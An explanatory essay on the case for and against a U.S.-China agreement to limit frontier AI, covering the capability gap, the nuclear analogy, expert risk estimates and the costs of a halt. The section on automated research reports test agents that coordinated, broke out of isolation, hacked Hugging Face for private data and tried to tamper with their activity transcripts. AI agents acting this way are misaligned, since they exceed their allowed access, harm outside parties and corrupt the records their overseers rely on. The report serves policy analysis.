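# A U.S.-China agreement to limit frontier AI: the case for it, the proposals, and the obstacle of competition between developers

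## What frontier AI is and what "nonproliferation" means for it

A proposed U.S.-China agreement to limit frontier AI would have the two leading countries in artificial intelligence restrain the development or spread of the most capable systems. As of early December 2026, no such agreement exists. Washington and Beijing agreed at a September summit to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither limits what either country builds. People who want more often borrow from the history of nuclear weapons, especially the word "nonproliferation". That word has a fairly exact meaning, but people in the debate often use it to mean something else.

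"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A model is general-purpose if the same model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, drafting contracts, answering medical questions and looking for security holes. A developer is a company or laboratory that trains frontier models.

### How a developer builds a frontier model

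Developers train frontier AI on chips that carry out a huge number of simple multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and a developer links many thousands of them in a data center. The chips run a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a large part of the public internet, and after each batch of predictions the software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. During post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further using narrower material, such as worked examples, human ratings, and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

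The usual measure of this effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023. For Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, it estimates 5 × 10²⁶, about 24 times as much, though it labels the Grok 4 figure speculative.

More compute generally produces a better model, with diminishing returns. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) write that the past decade has shown that very good researchers can achieve a lot with ever-larger networks and datasets, but that ten times the computing power yields much less than ten times the performance.

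AI capability also depends on algorithms, meaning the methods of training, because better methods get the same ability out of less compute. According to Epoch's data, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was trained with about a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4. Yet it scores 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many tests into one score, while GPT-4 scores 126. Grok 4 scores 147, and the error bars of the two newer models overlap, though Kimi K2 Thinking used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated compute. Better algorithms may not explain all of these gains. Data improved too, and a later developer can train its model on the outputs of an earlier one, a practice called distillation, which transfers part of the older model's ability.

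Post-training complicates the measure further, because a rule that counted only the pre-training run would miss most current training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute falls from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent in late 2026, while post-training's share rises from about 5 percent to a projected 55 percent.

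### Who the developers are

In the United States, the main developers are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. China has large technology companies, including Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent and ByteDance, and startups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax and Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. When CAISI, the U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it also found a growing number of Chinese companies working at their country's frontier. An agreement that covered only the two or three best-known Chinese companies would therefore leave out firms that might lead a year later.

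According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Most of the Chinese companies release their best models as open-weight, meaning anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter them, while the leading American developers keep theirs closed and sell access.

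### How far China trails

Writers on this subject most often quote Epoch AI's estimate that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For each day in the series, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long it had been since the best American model scored that low, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month gap comes from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. The data behind the average end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

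CAISI (2026), a U.S. government evaluation, reached a similar estimate with a different method. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The method, borrowed from school examinations, assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting this formula to thousands of results yields one ability score per model. DeepSeek V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task.

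DeepSeek's own test results suggested a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 got 97 percent and GPT-5.5 got 100. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has kept private, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and easy tests give models similar scores near the top. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, also found a larger gap in October 2026, when it rebuilt its index to put 60 percent of the weight on private tests or hidden answers. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The weights of that open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet been released. Among models whose weights were already out, the top score was 32, compared with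 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Measured in percent, the gap looks smaller still. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the gap at "around 3 percent" by October. Converting a percentage gap in scores into months requires knowing how fast scores rise and how close the leaders are to the maximum. These figures therefore do not contradict Epoch's, but they are less useful for judging who could catch whom, and when.

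Some comparisons are between open-weight and closed models. These also show roughly how far Chinese models trail, because most of the leading open models are Chinese. Epoch AI found in the spring of 2026 that open models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at the upper end of that range. Such estimates can be based on little data. CAISI, for example, derived its cyber score for Kimi K3 from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it gave the score a wider margin of error.

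A fair estimate of the gap in general ability between U.S. and Chinese models in 2026 is six to eight months, and 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half. Ahmed (2026) argues in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could stretch it to nine. All these estimates are based on models that outsiders can test. They exclude models that developers keep in-house, so the gap between the laboratories could be larger or smaller than the gap between their products.

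### Five terms and a treaty

The size of the lead matters because several kinds of restraint are on offer, and they treat the leader very differently.

| Term | Meaning | Whom it binds | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Keeping a dangerous capability from those who do not have it | Those without it, and those who might supply it | Acquisition and transfer; the holders keep what they have |
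| Arms control | Limits that rivals accept on themselves | The rivals | What each of them builds or uses |
| Halt | An agreed stop until the parties meet stated conditions | Every developer under the parties' control | All development of more capable AI |
| Pacing | Slowing down, or tying each step to safeguards | One developer, one country's developers, or several countries, depending on the proposal | Speed |
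| Confidence-building measure | A voluntary step, such as a hotline, that reduces misunderstanding | Nobody, legally | No capability at all |

These overlap in places. A halt that two rivals accept is a drastic form of arms control, and so is pacing if both sides commit to it. Pacing by one side alone is different. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that democracies pace their own developers without any commitment from China, but by no more than the lead that American companies hold over it. Qian bases her critique on that condition.

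Proposed halts usually target superintelligence, which among researchers means AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. The U.S. government now uses the word in another sense. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, leaves earlier regulations and contracts unchanged, so official papers will use both sets of terms for years. A passage quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives SI the definition that artificial intelligence already has in U.S. law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. That definition would seem to cover an ordinary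 spam filter. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) immediately pointed out the obvious risk of confusion. In the American account of the September summit, "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" means talks about AI in general. The Chinese account uses the term "AI".

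Nonproliferation got its meaning from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and which nearly every state has joined. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All others join as non-nuclear-weapon states.

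States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (Article III). In exchange, they keep an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the other parties promise to share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible (Article IV). The nuclear-weapon states promise not to give the weapons to anyone or help others build them (Article I). All parties promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament (Article VI). A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests (Article X).

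The bargain is lopsided because the treaty requires only the states that gave up nuclear weapons to accept inspection, and it doesn't limit how many warheads any state can have. The United States and the Soviet Union had to negotiate limits on their arsenals in separate agreements, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. The last successor to these agreements, New START, expired in February 2026.

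If the NPT were applied to AI as written, the United States and China would both be among the "haves". They would agree to keep everyone else from getting frontier AI and promise to discuss restraint at some point, while continuing to build the technology themselves.

### Four policies that people call nonproliferation, or could

American export controls are a clear case of nonproliferation because they restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China while leaving American developers free to train whatever they like. But China never agreed to the controls and gets nothing for complying, so they lack the bargain at the center of the NPT. Brundage and Werner judge that the controls have slowed China's catching up but also pushed its researchers to do more with fewer chips. They think the controls delay a powerful Chinese AI but cannot prevent one.

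A joint effort to keep powerful models away from terrorists would be nonproliferation with China as a partner, much as the nuclear powers are partners under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The shared interest is real enough. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser, lists cyberattacks on infrastructure, new bioweapons and AI-guided drones as dangers that either country could face from non-state groups. Neither government would have to cap its own training, but the burden would fall unevenly. CAISI observes in its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 that users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however sturdy they are. A serious version of this policy would therefore involve asking developers to stop publishing the weights of their strongest models. Mostly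 Chinese developers do this, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to change much less.

An incident hotline can prevent an accident, but it does not restrain either side. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), the September 2026 dialogue and incident channel are measures of this kind and not arms control, because they have no means of verification or enforcement and do not change the balance of AI power. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) cites several accounts that the channel so far amounts to an open line between the U.S. Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier. Such measures are also easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing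 information about its armed forces under a similar European agreement.

A cap on both countries' own training is arms control, because it binds the developers that nonproliferation leaves unrestricted. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines a version in which the NATO countries and China accept a limit on the computing power used to train any one model and raise it in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions. It also requires the largest concession from the country with the most chips, which for now is the United States. A compute cap on its own is closer to pacing development than halting it. Finke stresses that progress would continue even under a limit below today's normal scale, because training data and algorithms keep improving.

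Much of what is called nonproliferation in AI belongs with this last case. One example is the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Its preamble appeals to earlier "arms control and nonproliferation agreements", and an accompanying note cites the NPT's near-universal membership as an example. But the draft aims to stop everyone, including its signatories, from building superintelligence, which is far more than the NPT required of the nuclear powers. Finke, too, counts the NPT among the precedents for his compute cap. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban that would stop American developers from building superintelligence, with penalties on a par with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, Tom's Hardware reports.

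A quick way to sort such proposals is to ask whether OpenAI or DeepSeek would have to stop training something. If so, the proposal is arms control or a halt, and it has to overcome the reluctance of two rivals to limit themselves. Evidence that the world kept nuclear weapons from spreading is only weak support for such a proposal. The treaties that limited the superpowers' own arsenals are better precedents, but according to War on the Rocks, great powers have little appetite for new ones.

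### Where the nuclear comparison holds, and where it breaks

The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for hardware. Nuclear inspection works largely because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, hard to make, and possible for inspectors to account for. Frontier AI needs advanced chips in very large numbers. Qian thinks the supply of advanced chips and memory is the main limit on China today, and that the country's abundant electricity cannot make up for it. Data centers are also conspicuous and take time to build. Finke, drawing on Epoch's data, puts the fastest completed buildout of a frontier data center at about four months, and the shortest planned build time for one that draws a gigawatt at 12 months. Chips and data centers therefore give inspectors something physical to count. Brundage and Werner expect that any commitments the two countries make will depend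 on tracking the use of computing power.

Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Sullivan grants that splitting the atom also has both kinds of use, but the line between them is fairly clear, and the IAEA has long experience policing it. With AI, the model that speeds up medical research may also help design a pathogen. This makes the NPT's central trade hard to apply to AI. A government can offer a reactor as a reward while withholding the bomb, but an AI model offered as a reward may itself be dangerous. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It tries to preserve the trade by promising access to AI that stays well clear of superintelligence. Someone would have to decide where "well clear" begins, which is difficult because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it.

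AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Nuclear arsenals, as Yang writes, belong to a handful of states and sit in known places under a chain of command. A model's weights fit on ordinary storage drives, and once a developer publishes them, no treaty can reverse the release. AISI, quoted in The Decoder, warns that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The spread is already wide. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Governments can still restrict the supply of plutonium after knowledge of how to build a bomb has spread, but once a model's weights are public, only the chips to run it remain scarce, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

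Better algorithms also undermine the counting of chips, though more slowly. Each year, a given level of AI ability takes less compute to reach, as the comparison of Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-4 suggests, whereas the plutonium needed for a given bomb design stays the same. A fixed ceiling on compute would therefore permit more capable models each year unless negotiators regularly lowered it. Lowering it would bring smaller and smaller data centers under the rules, including many that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

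Sullivan also lists private ownership as a difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Competing companies develop American AI, whereas no nuclear power left its warheads to several rival corporations. A president who signs a limit on AI must therefore also impose it on companies that are trying to exceed it.

Nuclear weapons and frontier AI differ most in the source of the danger. A warhead does nothing until someone decides to use it, and nuclear diplomacy was driven by fear of what one state might do to another. Supporters of AI limits share that fear but add one with no nuclear counterpart, that a sufficiently capable system might pursue aims its makers never intended and escape their control. If they are right, the country that builds such a system first is among the first endangered by it, and so has a reason to hold back even from a capability that its rival lacks. If they are wrong,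 limiting one's own AI looks like any other military sacrifice, and a large one. Nuclear negotiators argued about numbers and inspections, but they basically knew what the weapon could do. Expert opinion on AI, as Sullivan describes it, ranges from those who think it is a "normal" technology that will take decades to adopt fully to those who expect an explosion toward superintelligence within a few years.

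## The argument for an agreement, premise by premise

People who expect an explosion toward superintelligence have an obvious reason to want an agreement, but someone who finds that forecast far-fetched may want one too. The argument has four premises:

1. Continued frontier development carries a serious risk of catastrophe, through loss of control, misuse or war between states.
2. One country's restraint is not enough to deal with that risk.
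3. The United States and China together could bring in the other countries, or hold them back.
4. The costs of an agreement are worth bearing.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) defend all four premises in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and want a halt that could last decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greminger (2026), who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, asks for much less in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. He backs a light compact with shared definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together.

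### How experts rate the risk

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. Some of them estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version of the question, and their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large estimates.

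AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

These are the best numbers available, but they are weak. AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 researchers, about 10 percent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 of the replies. Staff of the frontier companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers also depend heavily on wording. One group in the survey gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. A different group, asked about automating every occupation, gave even odds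 by 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, but the estimates are 56 years apart. When answers are this sensitive to wording, the difference between 5 and 10 percent doesn't mean much.

Other estimates depend even more on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction, the median audience member chose the 40-to-60 percent range on a similar question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of under 0.01 percent from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, 99.9 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and 10 to 20 percent from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate as 50 percent. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business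 Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Experts give higher odds to catastrophes short of extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But "catastrophe" included losses above $100 billion, so a cyberattack that did that much damage would count even if nobody died. The study drew its panel from people who work on AI's harms, some of whom nominated themselves. The survey is better evidence about misuse and disruption than about extinction.

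Alarm about AI and optimism about it often go together. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results of an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good.

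### Automated research and the break-in at Hugging Face

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the danger could arrive quickly. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the company employees signed in a personal capacity, so the paper is not company policy.

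An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven speedup that packs years of progress into months or less. AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which then do the research faster still. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a day of research takes an AI system roughly 5 × 10⁵ of them. If research were fully automated, that output could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

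More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues model this with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labor, λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labor grows in proportion to software quality, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1.

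Estimates of r from the history of three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

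That result is fragile. For two of the three subfields, the 90 percent range for r includes values below 1, at which there would be no explosion. The historical data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more chips. The calculation also assumes full automation and leaves out shortages of chips and data. Chan and colleagues discuss those shortages separately, along with tasks that resist automation and training runs that take three months or more. They conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence, but that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start one. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025 and also recorded the view that AI in research is a mundane extension of existing software tools.

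If the explosion happened, it would make each of the three dangers worse. People would have less time to check what the systems were doing. Someone with AI help could design a virus that spreads by itself, while a vaccine still has to be manufactured and given to each person. A state that expected its rival to turn a small lead into a decisive one might threaten or attack first.

Evidence on loss of control now also includes an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 internal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Each was supposed to work in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with transcripts of their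 activity.

So today's agents can cooperate to break out of the isolation that a leading developer relied on. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the break-in, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. As far as outsiders can tell, they weren't seeking power. That is only mildly reassuring, because people who worry about loss of control expect it to begin with systems that pursue an ordinary goal by means nobody approved. OpenAI's case wasn't unusual, since Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have reported unsanctioned behavior in their own hacking tests.

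The incident is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. Chan and colleagues treat lasting escape from an operator's computers as something more capable systems might achieve. The incident is even weaker evidence for a treaty, because better containment at OpenAI would have stopped the break-in, and American law could require such containment without China's agreement.

### What follows if the sceptics are right

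A sceptic can accept that the failures at Hugging Face happened and still doubt that such failures will lead to the end of humanity. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to have 22 forecasters and specialists, some worried and some sceptical, debate the danger. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptical group, mostly people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.12 percent.

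Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is intolerable, and that the nuclear industry and other fields take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent is only about 80 times smaller than 10 percent, so by that standard it warrants precautions too. But while a chance of one in 800 over the rest of the century can justify inspections and incident reports, it is a weak reason to stop a whole technology for decades.

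Judging an agreement also requires an estimate of how much it would lower the risk, but the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys estimated only the total risk. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 10 percent likely might expect a treaty to remove nearly all of that risk, or to fail and remove none.

### A lead of about six months

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They cite only one source, a 2025 comparison of countries' models by Artificial Analysis. Their estimate is consistent with other measurements of the gap, which range from six to eight months for 2026.

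Six months is the time a Chinese company would need to match the last model the Americans built before pausing. Superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues fear, is an unknown distance beyond that model, as they acknowledge. If Chinese companies then continued at the Americans' earlier pace, the American pause would have delayed superintelligence by about six months in total.

Chinese developers might well be slower, because they have far less computing power and would gain little from distillation once American models stopped improving. On the other hand, engineers and investors might leave the United States if it banned their work. The total delay would probably be longer than six months, but no evidence suggests it would last decades. If the danger is superintelligence built anywhere, a long American halt without China would fail to prevent it.

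One country can do a lot by itself about nearer dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and the most striking figures on automated research come from American companies too. Chan and colleagues start with steps that need no foreign partner: mandatory reports on how much AI research is automated, auditors placed inside the companies, and isolated computer networks for risky work.

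Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose an agreement because they think a developer needs a lead to be careful. A country that is seven months ahead, for example, can spend some of those months testing a model before going further. They want Washington to lengthen the American lead, for example with export controls, and use it for safety. Scher and colleagues list "race ahead while slowing opponents" among the rival plans and cite a 2024 essay by Amodei for it. Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow down by no more than the American lead follows the same logic.

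The plan makes sense for any precaution that takes weeks or a few months. Whether that is enough time depends on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get AI systems to reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Scher and colleagues would lift a halt only after researchers had been solving such problems for years, and they doubt that even a five-year pause would be long enough. If they are right, no lead that anyone has measured is nearly long enough. But seven months might be plenty if alignment turns out to be ordinary engineering.

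An intelligence explosion would make it harder for the leading country to use its lead to be careful. If both countries sped up tenfold, a seven-month lead would give the leader only about three weeks before its rival caught up. If only the leader accelerated, its lead would grow, and it could eventually slow down without losing it. But it would first have to go through the fastest and least supervised stretch of development, while its rival had a strong reason to stop it.

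The lead also helps only if the companies that hold it use it to be cautious. Several American companies are competing with one another, and each is focused on its lead over the others, which is smaller than the country's lead over China. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while American developers were more than half a year ahead of China. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". One departing employee's account is weak evidence. Governments could make companies use the lead for caution, but then the plan would depend on domestic regulation as well as on being ahead.

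### Everyone else

A U.S.-China agreement would leave out about 190 other countries. Scher and colleagues think that without worldwide enforcement, the next-closest developer would overtake the U.S. and China within a couple of years, but they expect most states to follow the two leaders. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while holdouts would face sanctions and lose their supply of chips. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a forbidden project by other means.

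For now, hardware gives the two governments a good deal of leverage, because few companies can make the chips that frontier training needs. But the governments do not control all of those companies, so they would need cooperation from Taiwan, which produces most cutting-edge chips, and from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print them.

The leverage also weakens as AI training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in five years and less than 2 × 10²⁰ in ten. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, equal to roughly two years of normal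 progress. Holding back the rest of the world for five years therefore looks feasible with chip controls and hard diplomacy. To do it for decades, the two countries would have to suppress research that reduces the computation needed for training. Scher and colleagues accept this, though they say restricting research is normally a bad idea.

Other countries may also fear that the agreement would leave Washington and Beijing in charge permanently. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the two would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement and would decide whom to add. States without nuclear weapons would have reason to be suspicious, because they have waited more than half a century for the nuclear powers to disarm.

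How justified the fear is depends on the agreement. The complaint would be fair if the two leaders kept building frontier AI while denying it to everyone else, but in a real halt they would go without it too. However, a halt is meant to end eventually, and one suggested condition for ending it is a single, globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. Whoever ran that project could hold the monopoly that other countries fear, so those countries would want a say in the project before signing an agreement. Scher and colleagues reply that a race is worse on this count, since it could leave one to ten people at a private company in control of superintelligence.

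### What an agreement costs

The least visible harm of a halt is the loss of benefits AI would have brought. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. A long halt would leave some people ill who might have recovered. Scher and colleagues would preserve some of the benefits by keeping today's AI available and making exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They admit that the halt would also hurt industry and financial markets.

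The United States would give up its lead as well. President Trump told reporters in July 2026 that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", a remark Greminger quotes with concern. Many Americans who wouldn't put it that way still think a world where China had the strongest AI would be worse than a risky race. They see an agreement as dangerous because China might cheat.

If both countries honored a halt, China would not pull ahead. Chinese developers could at most catch up to American ones at the agreement's limit, and American companies would still have far more chips, held under inspection and ready for use if the deal collapsed. The risk is therefore that China could run a secret project for long enough to matter, and the size of that risk depends on how well each side can monitor the other.

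Hawks and safety advocates may disagree less about China than about how likely catastrophe is, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an American official thinks that Chinese dominance would be a tenth as bad as human extinction, and that signing a halt would make dominance 10 percentage points more likely. That increase would be as bad as one percentage point of extinction risk, so the halt would have to cut extinction risk by more than one point to be worthwhile, even before counting lost benefits. If the official believes extinction risk is 10 percent, the halt would have to remove more than a tenth of it. If the official believes it is 0.12 percent, even eliminating the risk would not justify the halt.

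Another drawback of a halt is the surveillance needed to enforce it. Governments would track chips, monitor training runs and watch perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of researchers with the relevant skills. Inspectors could steal commercial or military secrets. Chan and colleagues, who favor some controls, warn that a government could use a badly designed control to slow down every company except the one it favors.

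Scher and colleagues answer that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that uncontrolled AI development is the greater threat to freedom. Expert forecasts give the second claim some support. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimate a roughly 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. But nobody has made a matching forecast for a world with a strict AI treaty. Governments would gain the new powers as soon as a treaty took effect, while the size of the danger it is meant to prevent is a matter of judgment, so this reply will mostly persuade people who already think superintelligence is near.

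### What a halt needs and what a modest agreement needs

| Premise | To justify a halt | To justify a modest agreement on safeguards and incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is serious | A substantial chance that developers lose control of superintelligence, with no quick technical fix | Any one of the three dangers, even at fairly low odds |
| One country is not enough | A lead of months cannot buy the years that safety work would take | Two countries do somewhat better together than apart |
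| The two can bring in or hold back the rest | Nearly every country, for as long as the halt lasts | Useful, but two countries can start alone |
| The costs are worth bearing | Lost benefits, a lost lead and wide surveillance all weigh less than the risk removed | The time of officials and some shared information |

The case for a halt also depends on timing, since someone could accept every premise and still want the two countries to wait until the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which is far more intrusive than controlling training alone. Waiting also lets chips spread to more places. These are strong reasons to prepare early, but not necessarily to stop now.

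Chan and colleagues take that middle position. In their summary for GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, they want governments to secure agreements to pace progress "if needed" and to develop the means of verification in advance. They do not call for a halt. A pacing agreement still needs China, since neither country would slow down alone for fear of falling behind, but one can support it without believing that alignment will take decades.

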